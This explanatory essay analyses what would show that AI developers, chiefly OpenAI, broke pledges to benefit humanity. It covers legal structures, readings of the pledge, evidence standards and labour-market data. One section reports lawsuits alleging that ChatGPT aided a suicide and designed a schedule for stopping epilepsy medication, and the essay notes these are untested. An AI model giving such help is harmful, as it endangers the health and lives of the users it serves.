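# What would show that an AI developer broke a pledge to benefit humanity

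## What AI developers have pledged, and five ways to read it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Alphabet's subsidiary Google, build some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Each has pledged, in a public or legally adopted statement, that its AI will benefit humanity. Each pledge is about a sentence long, and its legal weight depends greatly on where the company made it. Whether a company has broken its pledge depends on what it promised, and the wording can be read in several ways.

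### The wording and where it stands

In *Our structure*, OpenAI states that its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reported that earlier versions of the mission also included language about safety, which OpenAI has since removed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter, a page of principles for carrying out the mission, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

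The mission sentence appears on web pages, including the home page of the OpenAI Foundation and a policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June. More important, it appears in two certificates of incorporation, the founding documents that companies file with a state. One belongs to the nonprofit that began OpenAI in 2015 and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The other belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that the Foundation controls and that took its present form in an October 2025 restructuring.

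The sentence's legal effect depends on each body's legal form. A nonprofit corporation has a charitable purpose and no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce those duties, so American states give the task to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the office supervises charitable trusts, checks that they comply with their founding documents and protects their assets, and its authority covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

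A public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The people meant to benefit cannot enforce that duty. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and they have a financial interest in one side of it. This was a central complaint in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed an early plan for the restructuring.

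The same sentence therefore binds the two boards to different degrees. The Foundation's directors must act to further the mission, and an attorney general can take them to court if they do not. OpenAI Group's directors may weigh the mission against profit, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. The two attorneys general obtained that exception in 2025.

The Charter's status is less clear. It is a web page, which a company can rewrite, but the attorneys general made it a condition of the restructuring that OpenAI Group use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. The California Attorney General also required the company to publish the Charter. Its most specific promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Not For Private Gain's *Statement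 on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts the Charter's adoption as an important concession, but adds that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it was not.

Anthropic's pledge is also in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a PBC, and its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general don't have the power over it that they have over the OpenAI Foundation. Instead, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial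 stake, which generally elects and removes a majority of the board. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis questioned how much power this gives the trustees. He said they cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and might not manage to remove a majority of them in a disagreement.

Google DeepMind states on its website that its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit corporation, so its directors, unlike those of a PBC, have no duty to weigh that mission against returns. Google's 2004 share prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay noted, was not legally binding either.

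The legal scholar Lévesque (2026) compared the three companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all of them put money first when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal form. Even if she is right, the legal form still determines who can complain, and to whom.

The three companies also promise different things. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe an activity, developing or building AI, and name humanity's benefit as its aim. A company can honestly pursue an aim and fail to achieve it. OpenAI commits to a result, because it pledges to "ensure" that "all" of humanity benefits. Its pledge is the most demanding of the three as worded, so it best shows how much the words leave undecided.

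### What OpenAI's sentence leaves open

"All of humanity" could mean every living person individually. It could mean the human species as a whole, just as a new park can benefit a town even if some residents never visit it. Or it could include people not yet born, in which case a developer could accept losses today for the sake of a safer next century. Anthropic's use of "long-term" suggests that future people count. OpenAI's sentence doesn't indicate whether they do.

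"Benefits" is no clearer. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), describes people gaining "capability and agency" and becoming "happier and more fulfilled", which are different goods and do not always occur together. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's board chair (Taylor, 2025), describes two ways a benefit could reach someone, through the company's products or through grants that the Foundation pays for out of its stake in the company. A person who never uses ChatGPT could therefore still benefit from a medical treatment that the Foundation helped to fund. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, quoted in Willison (2026), was slightly more specific than later versions, listing "cultural, social and technological improvement" where they have only "benefit".

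Whether someone is better off also depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare their present one. Suppose a translator earned $40,000 a year before OpenAI released a new model and earns $30,000 after. Compared with her own past, she has lost $10,000 a year. But if a rival would have released an equally good model six months later, OpenAI cost her only about six months of that difference, or $5,000 in all. Altman seems to have the first baseline in mind when he promises to help "make the future better than the past". The second, though, has been part of OpenAI's reasoning from the start. In a 2015 message that Not For Private Gain reproduced, Altman argued that AI was probably "going to happen anyway" and that someone other than Google had better build it first. The second baseline favors developers, because they can answer almost any complaint about harm by saying that a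 competitor would have caused the same harm a little later.

The sentence gives no date. Read literally, it does not apply to systems that fall short of AGI, so OpenAI could answer a complaint about a current product by saying that the promise concerns a later one. The Charter makes that answer difficult, because in it OpenAI undertakes to act in humanity's best interests "throughout" AGI's development and to avoid harmful uses of "AI or AGI". It is still unclear how long a loss may last before it counts. For example, someone who is out of work for two years and then finds a better job may count as harmed after one year and helped after three.

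The remaining word is "ensure", which in ordinary English means to make certain of a result. Someone who promises to ensure something and fails has not kept their word, however hard they tried. OpenAI's other statements suggest a weaker meaning. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which is a promise of effort in proportion to power. Altman is blunter: "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." That is surely true, but it is odd to publish it beside a mission statement whose main verb is "ensure". The two statements are consistent only if "ensure" means something like "do everything in our power to bring about". The Charter is more lenient than the mission sentence in one respect, because OpenAI will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the goal. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's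 president, Greg Brockman, making a similar point: "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity."

OpenAI could have settled some of these questions. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that OpenAI should use the new company's certificate to spell out what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which would make the commitment public and durable. Instead, the company adopted the nonprofit's existing mission under the agreement with the California Attorney General.

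### Five readings

A reading is an interpretation of the pledge precise enough to determine what would violate it. OpenAI's wording reasonably supports five readings.

The Pareto reading, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that the developer promises that at least some people gain and no one is left worse off. A single person with an uncompensated loss is enough to break the pledge. The nearest phrase in the Charter is "for the benefit of all", which, taken strictly, means that everybody gains. The Pareto reading is weaker because it allows for people whom AI doesn't affect.

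On the floor reading, the developer promises that every person will reach a stated minimum of benefit or protection. The minimum might be access to a capable model or a certain level of income. Once everyone has reached it, any amount of inequality is compatible with the pledge. The Charter's phrase "the benefit of all" supports the universal scope, but the Charter names no minimum. Altman comes closer to naming one with "giving everyone access to AI", and closer still with a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", though he words this as a hope.

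On the distributive reading, the developer promises that the gains will be shared widely or fairly. It can break this promise even while making everyone on Earth a little richer, if nearly all of the new wealth goes to a few people. OpenAI's Charter directly supports this reading, since its first principle is headed "Broadly distributed benefits." But "broadly" refers to how many people should share in the gains and doesn't specify how much each should get.

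In moral philosophy, a side constraint is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. On the side-constraint reading, the pledge forbids certain acts, such as serious harm or undue concentration of power, whatever the gains. OpenAI accepts such a limit in its Charter when it commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", though "unduly" leaves the company considerable discretion. Its promise to stop competing with a safer rival is also a side constraint.

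On the final, procedural reading, the developer promises that certain people will make the decisions, for certain reasons and with certain disclosures. An outsider could find a violation by learning who decided and why, without measuring anyone's welfare. OpenAI writes in the Charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary duty is an obligation to act loyally in someone else's interest. In the same paragraph, OpenAI promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Altman adds that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs", and that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change.

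A sixth possible reading is that total benefit exceeds total harm. Altman expresses a belief of this kind when he calls AI "hugely beneficial on the whole". This reading fits Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's pledges better than OpenAI's, since neither developer writes "all", and Google DeepMind speaks elsewhere of improving "billions of people's lives", which is not everyone's. It is a weak reading of OpenAI's sentence because total benefit can exceed total harm while hundreds of millions of people lose, and it would be strange to say that such an outcome benefits all of humanity.

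A pledge can have more than one of these meanings. The Charter's two-paragraph first principle contains an aim about how benefits are distributed, two prohibitions and a duty of loyalty. A developer can meet one of these commitments without meeting the others.

### One case under every reading

In an invented case, a company releases a new model. Ten years later, 90% of people have higher incomes because of it. Another 5% lost their jobs to it and are poorer than they were. The model never reached the remaining 5%, who live exactly as before. In a world of about eight billion people, each 5% is about 400 million. The baseline for these comparisons is the day before the release.

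| Reading | Has the company kept its pledge? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | No | 5% are worse off; the unreached 5% do not matter |
| Floor | Depends on the minimum | If it is access to the model, the unreached fall short; if it is an income, anyone still below that income does |
| Distributive | Depends on the shares | 90% is a wide spread, but the figures omit who gained how much |
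| Side-constraint | Yes, unless the company did something forbidden | Whether mass job loss counts as harm to humanity, or the release put undue power in few hands |
| Procedural | Impossible to tell from the outcome | Who approved the release, for what reasons, and what they disclosed |
| Total benefit | Depends on the sizes | Whether the gains of the 90% add up to more than the losses of the 5% |

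To illustrate the last row, suppose the world has 100 people, of whom 90 gain an average of *g* a year and five lose an average of *l*. The total is positive when 90*g* is greater than 5*l*, that is, when the average loss is less than 18 times the average gain. If the winners gain $1,000 each and the losers lose $15,000 each, the world is $15,000 a year richer and the company has kept its pledge. If the losers lose $20,000 each instead, the world is $10,000 a year poorer and the company has broken its pledge. This counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If a dollar matters more to a person who has just lost a job, a smaller loss would be enough to break the pledge.

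The readings also differ on who has been wronged. Under the Pareto reading, it is the people who lost their jobs, and the company could remedy this by making up their lost income. If the pledge sets a floor of access, it is the 400 million people the model never reached, and the company could meet the floor by bringing them the model. Neither remedy would fix the other violation. Both groups have been wronged only under the strict version of "the benefit of all", in which everybody has to gain.

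A different baseline can also change the answers. If a competitor would have released the same model six months later, most of the jobs would have been lost anyway. After ten years, the 5% may be no poorer than they would have been without the company. In that case the Pareto violation in the table disappears, even though their actual circumstances are the same.

Under the procedural reading, whether a company that produced these same figures, leaving 400 million people poorer, broke its pledge depends on how it decided on the release. It would not have broken the pledge if its directors had read a forecast of the job losses, argued about it, published it and decided that the gains justified the release. It would have broken the pledge if managers had kept the same forecast from the board because they were about to sell shares.

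## What counts as evidence that a pledge was broken

Someone who accuses an AI developer of betraying its mission may mean that the company broke its word, tried and failed, missed a target, openly gave up the promise, or never meant to keep it. Each accusation needs different evidence. The outcome alone, whether good or harmful, does not show whether the developer kept its pledge.

### Five accusations and an example of each

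Suppose a developer promises in January to do everything it reasonably can to give every clinic in a country free use of a model that reads X-rays. It sets a target of 1,000 installations by December to track its progress.

If the developer has a working model and the money to install it, but supplies only the clinics that pay, it has broken its pledge.

If the developer's engineers spend the year trying to make the model work with the clinics' old scanners and never manage it, that is an honest failure. Patients are no better off than if the developer had broken its pledge, but it did what it said it would do.

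The 1,000 installations are a proxy target, a number that stands in for what the developer promised. If the developer makes only 800 because the other 200 clinics prefer to send their X-rays to a neighbor that has the model, it has missed the target without breaking the promise. It could also meet the target and still break the promise by installing the model on 1,000 computers that nobody switches on.

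Open repudiation is easier to recognize. In June the developer announces that it will no longer give the model to anyone for free. Being honest about its change of mind does not release it from the promise.

Whether the promise was insincere from the start depends on what the executives intended in January. If they had agreed by email in December never to give the model away, the promise was a lie, whatever happened afterward. They would still have kept it if a newspaper published the email and shamed them into supplying every clinic. A company can also make the promise sincerely in January and break it in November by accepting a hospital chain's offer to pay for exclusive use.

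### Promising a result and promising effort

The trouble with the old scanners counts as an honest failure only because the developer promised to try. If it had promised that every clinic would have the model by December, the same events would have broken the pledge, however hard the engineers worked.

UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, distinguishes a promise to achieve a result from a promise to make best efforts in its Principles of International Commercial Contracts. The principles address the same problem of interpretation that a pledge to humanity raises, although such a pledge is not a commercial contract and nobody could sue OpenAI under them. The commentary to an earlier edition gives the example of two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year but sells only 13,000, so it has plainly broken its promise. The other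 promises only its "best efforts" to expand sales. It has to do what a reasonable distributor would do, such as advertise and visit customers, and no sales figure would by itself show that it had failed.

When it is unclear whether someone promised a result or only an effort, UNIDROIT looks at the wording, the price and other terms, the normal risk of the task, and the other side's influence over the outcome. Price is little help here, because the public did not buy the pledge. The wording is more useful. In UNIDROIT's example, a builder who undertakes that the work "will be completed before 31 December" guarantees the date, unlike one who only undertakes to try. The opening of OpenAI's Charter says that OpenAI will "attempt" to build AGI itself, but that its mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone. The drafters could have used "attempt" for the mission too, so their use of "ensure"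 suggests a promised result.

The risk of failure and other people's influence over the result suggest the opposite. UNIDROIT's commentary describes a space agency that undertakes to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody should take that undertaking as a guarantee of success. There is no past failure rate to consult for making AGI benefit eight billion people, and the result depends partly on governments, rival companies and users.

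International judges have interpreted the same verb. A state that sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, a 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interprets this as a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", not a guarantee that the company will comply. The judges noted that a state cannot reasonably answer for every violation by people under its jurisdiction.

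OpenAI could use that reasoning for what other people do with AGI, but the reasoning fits the company's own conduct less well. A sponsoring state does not operate the mining ship, whereas OpenAI trains its own models and decides when to release them. One contract can contain both kinds of duty. In UNIDROIT's example, a repair firm owes best efforts on the repair as a whole and a definite result on replacing certain parts. A mixed interpretation of "ensure" also seems the most reasonable. OpenAI would answer for its own conduct, such as whether it releases a model it has judged too dangerous, and would owe its best efforts toward everyone's welfare.

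Under a best-efforts standard, OpenAI could not answer a complaint just by saying that it tried. UNIDROIT compares a party with a reasonable person of the same kind and expects more of a highly specialized firm. The ITLOS judges held that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. According to Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, the tribunal added in a later opinion on climate change that this kind of diligence must be "determined objectively" and does not depend largely on a state's discretion.

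Comparing a developer with its peers is difficult when only a handful exist, because they may all be falling short in the same way. UNIDROIT's rule on the quality of goods and services addresses a similar problem by requiring quality to be reasonable as well as average. According to the commentary, this lets a judge raise the standard in a market where the average is very poor. By analogy, a developer that skipped an obviously necessary safety test would fall short even if every competitor skipped it too.

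Under the Principles, someone who fails to deliver a promised result is excused only if the cause was an impediment beyond their control that they could not reasonably have taken into account when they made the promise. Pressure from competitors would be a weak excuse for OpenAI, which wrote in the Charter that it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

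### Fixing the assumptions before looking

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out that a physicist who gets an unexpected reading learns only that the theory or an assumption about the instruments is wrong. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

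The same is true of a pledge. Take the Pareto reading, on which no one may end up worse off, and the translator whose income fell from $40,000 to $30,000 after a model's release. Her loss contradicts the pledge only together with three further assumptions:

- **Baseline (B):** the right comparison is with her income before the release.
- **Cause (C):** the model reduced her income, and a recession, for example, did not.
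- **Time (T):** enough time has passed for the loss to count.

K is the claim that the company kept its pledge. K, B, C and T together imply that she is not $10,000 poorer. If she is $10,000 poorer, at least one of the four is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

A defender of the company can therefore keep K and reject one of the others. Perhaps a rival would have released the same model anyway, or the economy was weak, or she will earn more in five years. Any of these may be true, but if the defender chooses one after seeing her income, no figure could have counted against the company. Critics can cheat in the same way by picking whichever year looks worst.

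Both sides can prevent this by agreeing beforehand on the baseline, the date of measurement and a test of whether AI caused any loss. For example, before a release, a developer could predict that translators' inflation-adjusted median income will be no more than 5% below today's level three years later. It could also agree to accept responsibility for a larger fall unless incomes in jobs that AI barely affects have fallen just as much.

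An excuse offered after the fact can be valid, since unexpected things happen, but a valid excuse has consequences that someone can check. If a recession caused workers to lose income, people in jobs that AI barely affects, such as plumbers, should have lost income too. If a rival would have released the same model six months later, the rival should have had a comparable system close to completion.

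Some claims are too vague to test properly. "AI will eventually benefit humanity" has no date, so hardly anything short of human extinction could refute it. It would need to be reworded. Other claims are definite but hard for outsiders to check, such as "no single employee can copy our model's weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). To find out whether that is true, outsiders would need the company to disclose evidence or give an inspector access to its systems.

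The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had both problems, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments did not say what would be enough to fulfill them, so the researchers used their wording to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The indicators removed only some of the vagueness. For example, one is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which still requires considerable judgment from the scorer.

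Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. They acknowledge that a company could have excellent security and keep quiet about it for security reasons. Low scores are therefore evidence of a breach only if we assume that a company that had kept its commitment would have said so.

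### When the pledge is not yet due

The defense that OpenAI's pledge covers only AGI, and so is not yet due, weakened in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI said the model likely marks the arrival of AGI, which Franzen defined in the Charter's words.

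However, the company did not formally declare this. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes another reporter's account of the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that no contract still depended on the term. Outside specialists disputed the claim, as the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) indicates. If Brockman's personal belief is right, the pledge is due now, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can say when the pledge falls due.

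Contract lawyers have long dealt with promises that are not yet due. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, when an obligation depends on a future event, a party may not act in bad faith in the meantime in a way that would damage the other side's rights if the event occurs. Courts also recognize anticipatory breach, in which someone refuses to perform or makes performance impossible before the due date, but they define it narrowly.

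A leading California example is the state supreme court's decision in *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975). In 1965, the owners of a stallion, Fleet Nasrullah, agreed to breed him with two of H. B. Taylor's mares the following year. They then sold the horse for $1 million, shipped him to Kentucky and sent Taylor a letter saying he was "released" from his reservations. The court treated the letter as an express repudiation, a clear refusal to perform. But Taylor insisted on the contracts, and the sellers canceled the repudiation by arranging for the breeding to take place in Kentucky.

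In Kentucky, the buyers had sold shares in the stallion, and shareholders had first claim on him. They kept taking the days when Taylor's mares were ready, until Taylor gave up and used another stallion. The trial court awarded him damages, but the Supreme Court reversed. The justices reasoned that placing Taylor behind the shareholders had made performance harder and perhaps doubtful, but not impossible.

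That precedent counts against anyone who complains that an AI company puts investors ahead of the public. By this standard, the company has not broken its pledge as long as it could still keep it later.

New York's test is slightly looser. In *Princes Point LLC v Muss Dev. L.L.C* (2016), the Appellate Division, First Department, quoted a definition that includes a voluntary act that leaves someone "unable or apparently unable to perform". The same court has found that a book printer repudiated its printing contract by selling its printing operation, according to the New York Appellate Digest. If the OpenAI Foundation sold its shares and gave up control of OpenAI Group, it would be in much the same position as that printer. A developer that published the weights of a model able to help someone make a biological weapon would also have left itself unable to prevent that use, because nobody can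 recall the copies. Halving a safety team would be different, because it could make a good outcome much less likely but not impossible.

There is a case for a looser test when the promise is to humanity, under which it is enough to show that the developer's conduct made the pledge much less likely to be kept. The courts could be strict with Taylor because he was free to wait until the end of the breeding period and sue for an actual breach. Waiting is a poor option if the harm cannot be undone. But the looser test requires someone to estimate how far the chances fell, and the company and its critics will give different numbers.

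The UNIDROIT Principles let a party who reasonably expects a serious failure demand "adequate assurance" that the other side will perform, and end the contract if no assurance comes within a reasonable time. A regulator or journalist could make a similar demand of a developer, for instance by asking what it would do if making a model safe meant losing a billion dollars in sales. A refusal to answer would be some evidence, and so would an answer, though a reassuring one would be weak evidence because it is easy to give.

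### How far evidence should change a judgment

Evidence is diagnostic to the extent that it is more likely if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, says by how much it should change someone's mind. For a developer that is either sincere or insincere, the rule is:

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if insincere)

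Here, a sincere developer is one that would give up substantial profit to keep its pledge. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities that follow are invented.

Suppose the developer issues a press release about its devotion to humanity. A sincere developer would do this 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so even odds that the developer is sincere become 1.06 to 1. The observer's estimate of the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 51.4%.

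Suppose instead the developer holds back a finished model for three months, at great expense, to fix a danger that no outsider knew about. A sincere developer would do this 30% of the time and an insincere one 5%. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the estimate rises to 85.7%.

| What the observer sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Ratio | New estimate of sincerity |
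|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51.4% |
| No press release | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| Costly restraint | 30% | 5% | 6.00 | 85.7% |
| No costly restraint | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42.4% |

Given these numbers, an observer learns almost nothing from the press release, but its absence would be a bad sign because nearly every developer issues one. If a developer has shown no restraint that hurt its own interests, that is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most sincere developers would not have shown any either. Some of them would have had no dangerous model to hold back.

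The observer would need about 33 independent press releases to change their belief as much as one act of restraint would. In practice, a company that publishes one will publish the rest whatever its intentions, so the later ones add hardly any evidence.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. The press release is highly fakeable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if they fail to follow through. Public commitments can be costly signals, because a company that breaks one may lose money or reputation. But the company suffers that loss only if people can tell that it broke the commitment, which is a reason to give less weight to a pledge as open to interpretation as OpenAI's.

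An expensive act can be weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a regulator was about to order the three-month delay anyway, so that an insincere developer would also hold the model back 25% of the time. The delay costs the company just as much, but the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2 and the observer's estimate rises only to 54.5%.

The result also depends on how likely an observer thought sincerity was before seeing the evidence. With the original ratio of 6, a skeptic who gave sincerity a 10% chance would move to 40%, and an admirer who began at 90% would move to 98%, so they could agree about the evidence and still disagree about the company. These figures are probabilities that the company is sincere, not that it has kept its pledge, because a sincere developer can still break a pledge. To estimate the probability that the pledge has been kept, an observer would have to ask how likely the same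 evidence is if the pledge has been kept and if it has been broken.

With real events, the hardest thing to estimate is usually how often an insincere company would have done the same. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's own "critical" threshold. A company that cared only about profit might also have slowed the release, for fear of being blamed for a cyberattack.

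## If the pledge means that no one is left worse off

Under the Pareto reading, gains to billions of people cannot make up for a loss to one. Let Wᵢ(A) be the welfare of person *i*, meaning how well their life goes, in a world with the developer's AI, and let Wᵢ(B) be their welfare at the baseline. The developer keeps the pledge if:

- Wᵢ(A) ≥ Wᵢ(B) for every person *i*, and
- Wⱼ(A) > Wⱼ(B) for at least one person *j*.

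One counterexample disproves the claim that no one is left worse off, but no number of satisfied customers can prove it. The developer's AI must have caused the person's loss, since people can become worse off after its release for other reasons. Even then, if "ensure" promises only best efforts, the loss may be evidence of an honest failure rather than a breach.

### Deaths

Families' lawsuits against OpenAI are the most direct evidence, because each concerns a particular person. In October, the legal organization Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described a Canadian mother's case as part of "mounting litigation". States have also sued over chatbot harms.

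Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking her epilepsy medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint says her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

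An early death is a loss on almost any account of welfare, so the dispute is about whether ChatGPT caused Wan's death. Under the Pareto reading, she would not count as worse off if she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT, in the same way and with the same result. Her conversation logs and what she told her doctors would be the best evidence of this. The number of other patients ChatGPT had helped would not matter.

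### Lost jobs

Displacement probably affects many more people, but they are harder to identify. US employers blamed AI for 142,393, or 21%, of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put total cuts at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier.

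Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Workers may also misjudge the cause. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, 3% would be nearly five million people, but employers have attributed only 214,218 cuts to AI over the same period.

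Payroll records don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers each month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%.

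The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. If AI caused it, most of the losers are people who never got an offer and cannot say which job they would have had. But we don't need to identify them to show that the pledge was broken under the Pareto reading. If AI lowered a group's average welfare, at least one member must be worse off, because the average effect cannot be negative unless the effect on someone is negative. An average effect of zero, however, does not show that no one was harmed, since a million people could lose as much as another million gain.

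Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), while others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18 percentage points, while adjusting for education halved it to 9. That might mean employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason, or that AI does harm mainly in graduate jobs. The researchers call their results descriptive, not causal.

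Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar comparison with public data and repeated it for earlier downturns. Young people's employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16% relative to that of older workers. It fell by about 15% during and after the 2001 recession and 18% during and after the 2008–09 recession, when generative AI could not have been the cause. However, older workers in the same industries also lost jobs in those downturns, which has not clearly happened this time.

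Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to find out who actually used AI. They linked the answers to administrative records and compared adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark as well, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the decline in those years. But the records end in December 2024, before AI agents became capable of long tasks. The comparison would also miss harm that spreads to non-adopters, such as when an accounting firm that uses no AI loses clients to one that does.

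Later evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but they did find a sustained rise among college graduates in those occupations and spikes in claims after the layoffs most plausibly linked to AI. The number of displaced workers remains very uncertain, but it is hard to believe that it is zero, and one displaced worker is enough to break the pledge on the Pareto reading. However, these studies do not separate the effects of OpenAI's models from those of its rivals' models.

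### Four defenses

A developer could say that it promised everyone good prospects (the ex ante version of the test) rather than good outcomes (the ex post version). The ex ante version uses a person's expected welfare instead of their actual welfare. Expected welfare is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each was at the time of release.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 a year. The best forecast at release is that she has a 90% chance of becoming more productive and earning $46,000, and a 10% chance of losing her job and earning $20,000 elsewhere. Her expected income is 0.9 × $46,000 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $43,400, so she is $3,400 better off ex ante. If she then loses her job, she is $20,000 a year worse off ex post, and the developer has broken the ex post promise to her even though it kept the ex ante one.

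The ex ante promise is broken if someone could expect from the start to end up worse off. With these incomes, the bookkeeper's expected income drops below $40,000 once her chance of losing the job exceeds 6 ÷ 26, or about 23%. A company forecast of a 40% chance would show that the company broke the pledge, even if she kept her job.

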